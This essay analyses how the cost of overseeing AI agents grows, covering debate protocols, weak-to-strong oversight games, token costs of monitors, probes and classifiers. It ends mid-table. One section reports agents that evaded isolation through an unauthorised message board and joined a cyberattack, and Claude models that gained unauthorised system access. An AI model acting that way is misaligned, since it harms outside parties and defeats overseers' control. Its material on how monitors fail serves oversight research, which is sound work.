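A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. If every pair needed its own check, the work of oversight would grow roughly in proportion to the square of the number of agents.

The formula gives an upper limit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) uses it to count the possible links between agents, not the messages they send. A system's builders can also decide which agents may communicate. If all messages pass through a coordinator, 1,000 agents have 1,000 links.

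Organisations of people face the same problem and mostly solve it with hierarchies. If each overseer can supervise ten agents or ten other overseers, 1,000 agents need 100 overseers, with ten above them and one at the top, for a total of 111. Ten thousand agents need 1,111. The number of overseers stays at about 11 per cent of the number of agents, so its elasticity with respect to the number of agents is almost exactly 1.

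The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in 1967 that a hierarchy loses some control at every layer, which can limit how large a firm grows. Suppose each overseer passes on 90 per cent of what comes from below. Then 73 per cent reaches the top through three layers, and 66 per cent through four. If the firm added enough oversight to make up for the loss, and the cost rose in proportion, the elasticity would be about 1.05. It would reach 1.3 only if each layer lost half the information.

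Hierarchies are much worse at spotting trouble between agents. In the 1,000-agent example, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs share a first-line overseer, and 90 per cent share no overseer except the person at the top. Suppose two agents' actions look harmless separately but are dangerous together. If each overseer independently passes on 90 per cent of the evidence, the person at the top learns about both actions only 53 per cent of the time. The number of agents matters less here than whether anyone looks at their work together. Automated search across all the records could help, because the evidence wouldn't have to pass through the layers.

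### What coordination costs in practice

The steepest measured growth comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They counted turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response, and fitted this formula for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 1.685 to 1.763. The added 0.5 makes the elasticity slightly lower for small teams, about 1.5 for three agents and 1.6 for ten. By the formula, going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns, from about 51 to 157.

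The narrow interval makes the exponent look more certain than it is. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to averages for a handful of team structures, mostly with few agents. Three agents took an average of 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they debated with one another, so the formula partly measures how the agents were organised. The figure of 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation.

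Most of these turns are also part of doing the work, so they count as execution cost. If oversight cost grew only in proportion to the number of agents, the overhead ratio would therefore fall. The workload of a reviewer who read everything the agents wrote to one another would grow just as steeply as the number of turns, but a reviewer who checked only the finished result would avoid that growth.

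Work done by better models may need fewer agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. A central coordinator improved results by 81 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. A firm with better agents may still run more of them at once, but if they work on separate jobs, most pairs don't need to interact.

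Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to 32 on eight web-development tasks. Total token use grew more slowly than the number of agents up to about eight agents, and faster beyond that. But each task stayed the same size, so even below eight agents, adding agents increased the tokens used to build the same application. A team organised around a coordinator used about as many tokens as existing multi-agent systems and took longer.

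*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this pattern to the economies and diseconomies of scale in firms. It recommends comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs. By that test, a firm should stop adding agents well before coordination costs become unmanageable, which makes runaway growth in those costs less likely in carefully managed systems.

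Keeping records adds much less overhead. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, the source of the earlier figure of under 0.02 per cent for logging overhead, also measured how record-keeping time grows with the number of agents. Record-keeping took 1.37 milliseconds per agent with five agents, 1.29 with ten and 1.50 with 20, so the total time grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. These runs used simulated tools to isolate the record-keeping overhead, and the 0.02 per cent figure comes only from real runs with five agents.

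Someone still has to judge whether an agent should have done what its record shows. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* argues that full verification takes far more computation for agents that can run any program. The only general way to confirm that a model produced a given output is to run the model again on the same input, so verification takes at least as much computation as the original work, and k independent verifiers take at least k times as much.

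The paper only sketches a proof, and its result is about the level of the cost. An overhead ratio of k stays at k as agents improve, so oversight cost and execution cost have the same elasticity. Rerunning a model tests whether the agent used the model it claimed to use, not whether the result was good.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. METR counted more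 than 70,000 messages and files, according to Willison.

Twelve hundred agents form 719,400 pairs, more than ten times the number of messages and files. The pairwise formula greatly overstates the review work in this case, because the agents all used the same board and a reviewer wouldn't have needed to check each pair. Human review would still have been far too slow. At one minute per item, 70,000 items would take a person about 1,170 hours, or seven months of full-time work.

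OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and pausing some work. Fortune (2026) reports that new tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. OpenAI wrote in August that it required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work and for its new Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of cyber capability. Many training and evaluation jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

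Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside firm's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments remained paused until staff could review them or update the monitoring.

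Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally work on the first stage of model training switched to safeguards and security. The reassignment began before the July incidents. Gizmodo dates its start to early April, around the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of concerns about its cyber abilities. The timing suggests that the company was responding to what its models could do, which supports the idea that more capable models take more resources to govern.

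Neither company appears to have published these costs. If we assume, purely for illustration, that an engineer costs $500,000 a year, 150 engineers would cost about $31 million over the five months to the end of August. The delayed features and paused training could easily have cost more, and they wouldn't appear in a security budget.

Anthropic came closer to endorsing the hypothesis in a later assessment of the incidents, where it wrote that improving monitoring "becomes harder as models advance". In the model above, this would mean that c rises with capability. But Anthropic did not say how quickly this difficulty grows, and it made the remark while arguing for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

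Even complete accounts of the summer wouldn't be enough to estimate an elasticity. That requires comparable costs for at least two levels of capability, and the number of agents, their permissions and the safeguards around them changed along with the models. Some of the failures came from a badly configured test, which could have happened with a weaker model.

The companies may also have been making up for earlier underspending. Suppose a developer needs to spend $100 million on security for one model and $140 million for the next, which is twice as capable. The true elasticity is about 0.5. If the developer spent only $60 million on the first model and then, after an incident, the full $140 million on the second, the elasticity calculated from its spending would be 1.2.

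Some costs come much later. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins, the damages could cost OpenAI more than the monitoring it added in August.

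## The case that checking stays cheaper than doing

Some answers take far less effort to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 9,991 by trial can take 25 divisions, one for each prime below 100, but checking the answer, 97 × 103, takes one multiplication. For a 20-digit number, the same method could take hundreds of millions of divisions, and checking the answer would still take one multiplication. In the arguments for the hypothesis, by contrast, checking is always substantial work. In the retry model, for example, a review takes 20 per cent of the time a person would need for the task.

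Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, describes efficient verification as central to the P versus NP problem, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists think the answer is no. If agents' work resembled factorisation, they could take on ever harder problems while the effort of checking their answers hardly rose.

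But the difficulty of checking depends largely on what the reviewer has to establish. Anyone can confirm that a program has a bug by running it once on an input that crashes it. A reviewer who approves a change usually has to establish something closer to the absence of bugs, which no single input can prove.

### Checking a long computation

Some projects split a huge computation among volunteers' home computers. SETI@home, for example, used them to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could skip the search and report finding nothing. Projects usually guard against this by giving the same task to several volunteers and assuming that most of them answer correctly, which multiplies the amount of computing.

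Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, found a cheaper way for many computations. A weak computer, the verifier, puts random questions to the powerful one that did the work, the prover. An honest prover always passes. A dishonest one passes at most half the time, however powerful it is, so 20 independent repetitions cut its chance to less than one in a million. The verifier's running time is

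(n + d) · polylog(S)

Here n is the length of the input and S is the total number of steps in the computation. The depth, d, is the number of steps that must happen one after another, even with unlimited processors. "Polylog" means some fixed power of the logarithm. Suppose that power is 2, the input has a million symbols, the depth is 1,000 and the computation takes a trillion steps. The verifier then needs about 1.6 billion steps, roughly 600 times fewer than the computation. If the computation doubles in size but the input and depth stay the same, the verifier's work rises by only about 5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.07.

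The saving disappears if every step depends on the one before, because d is then about as large as S. The prover also does extra work to answer the verifier's questions. Goldwasser and colleagues show only that the prover's total work is polynomial in S, which could mean many times the original computation. A client who sends work to someone else's server may not care, but a firm that oversees its own agents pays for both the proving and the checking. The theorem therefore shows that the verifier's work can stay small, but it doesn't show that the overhead ratio can stay small too.

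### Debates between AI systems

Proofs of this kind require a mathematically precise task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers work that only human judgement can assess, such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. It treats human judgement as a "black box" that can be queried but whose rules are hidden. The main theorems about efficient proofs no longer hold when a computation relies on such a box, so the paper adds a second AI system that competes with the first.

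In a debate, one debater sets out its reasoning step by step, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the person makes the same number of judgements however long the reasoning is, so human checking time does not grow with the length of the work (an elasticity of zero).

The machines' share of the work does grow. In one of the protocols, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to check a computation of T steps. If the computation grows from a million steps to a billion, the logarithm rises by half, so the debater would need up to 50% more steps for each step of the original computation. This would support the by-share version of the hypothesis, but the increase is slow and is in computing time, not human time.

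The debates also need human judges only during training. When customers use the model, the debate continues without people, and the system accepts the first debater's output unless the second finds a flaw. The developer pays the human judges, which leaves the deployer to pay for a second model on every task.

This applies only if the model can write out reasoning that a person could check given enough time. The protocol also uses human judgement as the standard of correctness, so if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

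Writing out everything also takes a lot of work. For a software change, the first debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate avoids this by letting the debaters break a claim into smaller claims and pursue only the disputed ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who claims that a function returns the wrong value. The debaters narrow the dispute to which version of a library the live system uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

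A dishonest debater can exploit the debate format by breaking an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. The honest debater may know that the argument contains a flaw but be unable to locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early debate experiments.

In the newer protocol, the second debater estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, the first can't show that any estimate is wrong, and loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest second debater can win on average with computing power comparable to its opponent's.

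In return, the protocol rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, the conclusion is 90 per cent likely, but if each is 99 per cent likely, the conclusion is only 37 per cent likely. An honest debater can't reliably win with an argument this sensitive to small changes in probability. It needs a more robust one, such as a set of overlapping tests in which no single test is decisive. Where no robust argument exists, the firm loses good work, and this loss wouldn't appear in its oversight budget.

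*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient proofs with a single prover to computations that consult a black box, which could remove the need for a second debater in some cases. But these are all mathematical results, and none measures the cost of overseeing a working agent.

### When quality shows late

Much work has neither a precise specification nor steps that a person can judge reliably at the time. Catalini and colleagues distinguish "easy" from "shaky" verification. Protein structures and mathematical proofs are easy to verify because a person can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI system found it. Their examples of shaky verification include the drug thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term effects, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis.

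Unreliable verification may look cheap. An agent that manages a company's strategy could improve every quarterly figure while making decisions that ruin the company five years later. Checking the quarterly figures costs almost nothing, but it doesn't reveal the long-term harm that the owners care about. Catalini and colleagues think most work with such long delays, including corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital, is too expensive to verify properly.

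The objection is weaker for work whose parts can be checked separately. It may take years to learn whether a contract was worth signing, but a reviewer can tell today whether it names the right parties and whether its clauses contradict one another. Cheap checks could cover these parts, so that a lawyer would only have to decide whether the deal makes sense. The lawyer's cost would then depend on the number of deals and how hard they are to judge, rather than on how many pages the agent writes.

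### Checks that run by themselves

Once an engineer has written a test, running it takes almost no time or money. The same is true of a type checker, which finds certain kinds of inconsistency in code, and of a proof checker, which confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the last.

Suppose a set of tests costs $20,000 to write and 1 cent to run, and replaces the $15 human review from the first section's example. The tests pay for themselves after about 1,330 changes. After 100,000 changes, they have cost an average of 21 cents a change.

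Engineers also have to update the tests when the software's intended behaviour changes. If one change in ten alters that behaviour, and each update takes $30 worth of an engineer's time, upkeep adds an average of $3 a change. The total is now $3.21 a change, about a fifth of the cost of human review. But nearly all of that cost recurs with each change, so doubling the number of changes raises the total bill by about 94 per cent, an elasticity of 0.95. Automation in this example greatly lowers the cost but has little effect on how it grows with the number of changes.

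Agents could write and update the tests themselves, but an agent that has misunderstood the requirements may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, so the tests would pass anyway. Someone still has to decide what the software should do, although reading a short specification may take much less time than reading the code.

Formal mathematics has the same difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised one of their 2023 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The main theorem in their later work on prover-estimator debate was initially wrong because of a faulty definition of a robust argument. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to reject a false theorem, but they still have to judge which definition captures what they mean.

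### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

A language model can review work for which nobody has written a precise test, as Spotify's judge does. The price of such a review falls with the price of computing. In Catalini and colleagues' sketch of this idea, the cost of verifying a task becomes

min { w(S) · t_fb / S , ξ / K_C }

The first term is the human cost from their main model. The second is the cost of an AI review, where K_C is again the stock of computing and ξ is a constant. The cost of checking is the lower of the two. Doubling the stock of computing halves the cost of both the AI review and the work under review, so the ratio stays the same. The by-share version of the hypothesis therefore fails for any task that an AI system can review on its own.

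Catalini and colleagues regard using AI to review an agent's work as a trap. An AI reviewer may have learned from much the same data as the agent, so it may miss the same errors. The firm would then record more work as verified while the number of undetected errors grew, which they call "false confidence". They sketch this in a model but don't measure it.

Adding AI reviewers helps less when they miss the same errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and an AI reviewer misses 20 of them. If two more reviewers missed errors at the same rate but independently, all three together would miss about one. Now suppose that 15 of the errors come from a misconception that every model shares. Each reviewer still misses 20, but only five of those are errors that the other reviewers will probably catch. The three together miss the same 15, so the firm has tripled its spending on review to catch only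 five more errors.

Reviewers who all miss the same error still agree with each other, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. Reviewers from different developers might have fewer missed errors in common, and a person could estimate the remaining errors by checking a random sample, whose size needn't grow with the agent's output. The sentinel tasks described earlier would help only if the planted errors included the kinds that the models all miss.

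### When the overseer is weaker than the agent

A firm may also want its reviewer to be a smaller or older model, to save money or because it trusts that model more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the difference in ability between the reviewer and the model it oversees affects how well oversight works. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent the escape. They then related each model's skill in a game to its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

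These scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 per cent of the time. The table gives the overseers' estimated success against a system 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | What changes as models improve | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
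| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds sabotage hidden in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | The monitor improves, the AI barely does | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated all these percentages from lines fitted to the results of games between pairs of models. Each is the estimated chance that a chain of overseers would succeed, not an observed success rate. In the chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every check must succeed, so three checks that each succeed 80 per cent of the time will all succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

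The estimates fall further as the gap widens, which is a problem for a firm that keeps the same trusted model while its agents improve. In games that heavily favour the overseer, and where both sides gain equally from general ability, the best number of links is about 2.3 for every 400 points of gap. Doubling the gap therefore doubles the number of links, and each link needs its own overseer.

A firm that upgrades its reviewer along with its agent can keep the gap in general ability between them constant. The reviewer's success then depends on which side gains more skill from each point of general ability. The fitted lines imply that overseers would do better over time in Mafia, Debate and Wargames and worse in Backdoor Code. Suppose each extra point of general ability gave the saboteur one point of skill and the auditor only half a point. If both models gained 400 points of general ability,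 an auditor that used to succeed half the time would succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

The result for code is less worrying than it first appears. More capable saboteurs did better mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked, and when the programs did work, they were no better at hiding the sabotage. But the programs were short, and real sabotage could be spread over many files. The experiments also used models of GPT-4o's generation, which are far behind today's, and the models were role-playing deception because their prompts told them to.

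Engels and colleagues measured success rather than cost, so their results give no elasticity. They do show that we can't assume a cheap, weak reviewer will stay effective. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap between them becomes too large.

More recent work suggests that a weak model may help without being a reliable judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong one revises it. The criticism improved results both when the strong model was just answering questions and when it was training on the criticism. This could make review cheaper, but it relies on the strong model to make good use of the criticism, which an agent trying to hide something would have no reason to do.

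### Putting review where it matters

A firm can also save money by checking some tasks more than others. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for how much of each kind of work to delegate under review. If σ is the agent's success rate before anyone corrects its work, the share to delegate is proportional to

σ · √(σ(1 − σ))

This is highest when σ is 75 per cent. Suppose a software team has equal numbers of three kinds of task, and wants its agent to complete 40 per cent of all of them correctly before review. The formula gives:

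| Task | Agent's success rate | Weight | Share to delegate under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating documentation | 98% | 0.137 | 36% |
| Fixing bugs | 75% | 0.325 | 85% |
| Redesigning a database | 40% | 0.196 | 52% |

Azevedo argues that review adds little when the agent is nearly always right, and that too much of the work needs redoing when the agent is usually wrong. But the formula sets how much work to delegate, not how many hours to spend reviewing it. If the team applied it literally, the agent would get only about a third of the documentation, which it does almost perfectly, and half of the database redesigns, which it mostly gets wrong, an allocation few managers would accept.

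The formula also leaves out the harm an error would cause. Suppose the earlier $5 check, which catches 80 per cent of errors, is available for all three tasks. If a mistake in the documentation costs $10, the check prevents 16 cents of expected harm and isn't worth making. If a faulty bug fix costs $200, the check prevents $40. If a bad database redesign costs $5,000, the check still leaves $600 of expected harm, so the team may prefer to give that job to a person.

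A second result of Azevedo's bears more directly on the hypothesis. If a reviewer catches a share c of errors, the coverage needed to reach a target quality q is

(q − σ) / ((1 − σ) · c)

If a firm wants 80 per cent of an agent's work to be correct and its reviewer catches 65 per cent of errors, it has to review 85 per cent of the work when the agent's own success rate is 55 per cent. That share falls to 51 per cent when the agent's rate is 70 per cent, and to zero when it is 80 per cent. Better agents therefore need less oversight if the standard of quality is fixed, but more if the firm raises its standard quickly enough. An agent with a success rate of 97 per cent can't reach 99 per cent with this reviewer, even if the firm reviews everything.

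Both formulas require the firm to know how often the agent is right before correction, which Azevedo acknowledges is hard to observe. Firms more often see the quality of the finished work, after reviewers have improved it, a problem Azevedo calls "masking". In one of his examples, the agent is right 67 per cent of the time and its reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, so the finished work is right 90 per cent of the time. A firm with a target of 85 per cent might conclude that the agent no longer needs review. If it stopped reviewing, quality would drop to 67 per cent. By the formula, it should keep reviewing about 79 per cent of the work.

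Azevedo's remedy is to record results before and after correction. He tested the framework only on simulated data and a partly reconstructed software workflow. In the simulations, sending work to the right reviewer and prioritising uncertain items raised the success rate slightly, from 54.5 to 57.9 per cent. The simulated agents also didn't adapt to the reviewer, whereas a real agent trained to pass review might learn to take shortcuts where checks were rare.

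Another approach is graduated autonomy, in which a firm widens an agent's permissions as it proves reliable. The agent might begin by reading files, then propose changes for approval, then make reversible changes by itself while a person approves irreversible ones. Reviews are frequent at first, but they produce the evidence that justifies fewer reviews later.

The saving depends on how long the evidence stays valid. As calculated earlier, it takes about 300 error-free results to show that an agent's error rate is below 1 per cent. A team that completes 20 tasks a week needs 15 weeks to collect them. If it changes models every 12 weeks and restarts the count with each change, it never collects enough evidence to widen the agent's permissions. A large firm with thousands of tasks a week could collect the same evidence in a day or two.

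### The work left to people

Each of these methods reduces human checking for different work:

| Kind of work | Cheapest suitable check | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose answers are easy to confirm, such as factorisation or formal proofs | A program that checks the answer | Choose the problem and state it correctly |
| Software with clear requirements | Tests and type checkers | Set the requirements and keep them current |
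| Long arguments made of steps that people can judge | Debate between AI systems | Judge disputed steps in training |
| Frequent, low-stakes tasks without exact rules | AI review, with human checks on a sample | Look for errors that the models share |
| Decisions whose results appear years later | No reliable cheap check | Make or approve the decision and answer for it |

How fast oversight costs grow depends largely on how the mix of work changes. Suppose a firm's agents complete 1,000 tasks a month. A person has to review 10 per cent of them at $15 each, and machines check the rest at negligible cost, so human review costs $1,500 a month. Now suppose the agents' output doubles. If the share that needs a person stays at 10 per cent, the bill also doubles, an elasticity of 1. If better automated checks cut the share to 5 per cent, the bill stays at $1,500. If the agents move into work that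 is harder to specify and the share rises to 20 per cent, the bill quadruples to $6,000, an elasticity of 2, even though each review still costs $15.

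## What automated monitoring costs next to execution

A language model that monitors an agent runs up a bill of its own, which depends on how much it reads and writes. Dividing that bill by the agent's gives the overhead ratio for machine monitoring:

R = (p_in · T_in + p_out · T_out) / E

Here T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens the monitor reads and writes, p_in and p_out are the prices per token, and E is the cost of running the agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures a monitor's cost with essentially the same expression as the top line. That expression leaves out the cost of the engineers who build the monitor and the people who review its alerts.

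### One run at current prices

Suppose an agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5 for 50 turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to its record. The final record has 100,000 tokens. The agent wrote 40,000 of them, and the rest are instructions and tool output. The agent reads the whole record so far at every turn, averaging about 50,000 tokens each time, or about 2.5 million over the run.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Nearly all of the 2.5 million tokens the run reads are repeats, and Anthropic can keep recently processed text in a cache. Storing text there costs 125 per cent of the usual reading price, and reading it again costs 5 per cent. The run therefore costs about $0.50 for repeated reading, $0.50 for storing the record and $0.80 for writing, a total of $1.80. Without the cache it would cost $10.80.

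Now suppose that Claude Sonnet 5.5, at half those prices, monitors the run and writes 1,000 tokens in all:

| What the monitor does | Tokens read | Cost | Share of the agent's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the finished record once, in a half-price batch | 100,000 | $0.11 | 6% |
| Reads the finished record once | 100,000 | $0.21 | 12% |
| Rereads the record at every turn, with caching | 2.5 million | $0.51 | 28% |
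| Rereads the record every ten turns, at full price | 300,000 | $0.61 | 34% |
| Rereads the record at every turn, at full price | 2.5 million | $5.01 | 278% |

The same model watching the same agent can cost 6 per cent of the agent's bill or nearly three times the bill. The cached price also isn't guaranteed, because the standard cache lasts five minutes. If the monitor waits 20 minutes while the agent runs its tests, the firm has to pay to store the whole record again, unless it has bought a one-hour cache at a higher price.

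A monitor's output can cost more than its input. A thousand output tokens over 50 turns is enough for a score at each turn, but not for an explanation. Pramod and colleagues note that letting a monitor reason before it decides multiplies its output by ten to a hundred. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning a turn, the cached monitor would cost $1.50, or 83 per cent of the agent's bill, instead of $0.51.

A smaller model would be much cheaper. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens read for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. The monitor's instructions would push this record just over the limit, so reading it once would cost about 5 cents. Reading it in two halves would cost about 1 cent in total, but the monitor could miss a problem that shows only when the halves are read together.

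Smaller models may also miss more harmful runs. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors by how reliably they rated harmful runs as more suspicious than harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For one kind of misuse, monitors that read the whole record scored at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. For another, the best of these designs dropped from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. A firm can't tell from prices whether a smaller model will be worse at catching the misuse it faces.

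The cheapest options also read the record only after the run has ended, too late to stop anything. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alert comes after the agent first commits to a harmful step and before it carries out the harmful goal. The median interval between those two points was ten messages for one kind of misuse and two for the other. A monitor that checked every ten turns would usually be too late for the second kind, so a firm worried about it has to pay for a check at nearly every turn.

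### Longer runs

If each turn adds m tokens, the agent reads m tokens at the first turn, 2m at the second and so on, for a total of about mn²/2 over n turns. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples the reading, and the same is true for a monitor that rereads the record at every turn. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes how a coding agent resends earlier context with every request, so the final answer is only a small part of the tokens the firm pays for.

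With the same prices and the same 2,000 tokens a turn, the monitor's share of the agent's bill changes as follows:

| Turns | Agent's bill | Monitor reads once | Monitor rereads, with caching | Monitor rereads, at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.80 | 12% | 28% | 278% |
| 100 | $4.60 | 9% | 33% | 435% |
| 200 | $13.20 | 6% | 38% | 606% |
| 400 | $42.40 | 4% | 43% | 755% |

When the run doubles from 50 to 100 turns, the cached monitor's bill triples, an elasticity of about 1.6. If tasks that take a person twice as long also take an agent twice as many turns, this supports the per-task version of the hypothesis. But the agent's own bill also grows, with an elasticity of about 1.4, so the monitor's bill rises only slowly as a share of the agent's. That share can't exceed 50 per cent, because on very long runs the cost of repeated reading far exceeds every other cost, and Sonnet's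 cached price is half of Opus's. For a monitor billed at full price, the ceiling is 1,000 per cent.

The cost of a monitor that reads each part of the record once grows in proportion to the record's length, an elasticity of 1. Its share of the total cost falls as runs get longer, so the claim that governance takes a growing share does not hold for this kind of monitor.

In real runs, reading may grow more slowly than quadratically. Pramod and colleagues found that the gap between the two designs is smaller in practice, because it depends more on how often the monitor runs and how long the records are. A firm can also cap the record's length by summarizing its older parts, so that the amount the agent and monitor each read grows in proportion to the number of turns.

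*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports measured token use for a monitor whose cost depends mostly on the length of the run. The monitor used 2,300 to 3,400 tokens to set up for each run and another 3,600 to 4,700 at each step. At Sonnet 5.5's uncached prices, watching a 50-step run would cost 51 to 67 cents, or 28 to 37 per cent of the example agent's bill. The monitor's output would account for more than a third of that cost, although it makes up only about a tenth of the tokens.

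### Reusing the agent's own computation

A monitor can use a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes text, without rereading the text. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise signs of trouble in these activations. Because the model has already computed them, the only extra computation is running the probe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe's overhead also depends on how the developer builds it into the system. The monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) gets activations by running the conversation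 through the model a second time, so its measured overhead grows with the length of the conversation. If it used the activations from the agent's own run, each check would only require multiplying two lists of numbers together once.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can use probes. A firm that rents a closed model from its developer has to rely on the developer's probes or pay for a monitor that reads text.

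The best-documented fall in monitoring overhead comes from Anthropic's classifiers for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The company says the newer version adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed.

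Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own implementation of the original one:

| Design | Computing (original = 100) | Harmless traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers (original) | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier first, large one if it raises a flag | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
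| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The savings come from running the expensive classifier less often. In the third design, the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one and passes on about 10 per cent of conversations, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's. In the last design, the probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5 per cent, so the average is about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported saving. Testers also found fewer weaknesses in the last design, so detection was no worse in this case.

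Two of the headline figures need qualifying. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the original design's rate was only 0.073 per cent in the later comparison, so much of the drop may have come from changes in tuning and measurement. The 1 per cent overhead assumes the system protects Claude Opus 4, an expensive model. Claude Sonnet 4 has a fifth of its list price, so if prices reflect computing costs, the same classifier would add closer to 5 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. As models get cheaper to run, a monitor has to get cheaper at the same rate to keep the percentage overhead constant.

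These classifiers also do a narrower job than most agent monitors. They look for a few kinds of dangerous content, whereas an agent's monitor may have to decide whether the user wanted a file deleted. An overhead of 1 per cent shows what is possible for a well-defined danger, but it is weak evidence of how much overhead general oversight would add.

### What cheap monitors miss

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. They warn that using a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the model. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, but varied widely in what they missed:

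| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
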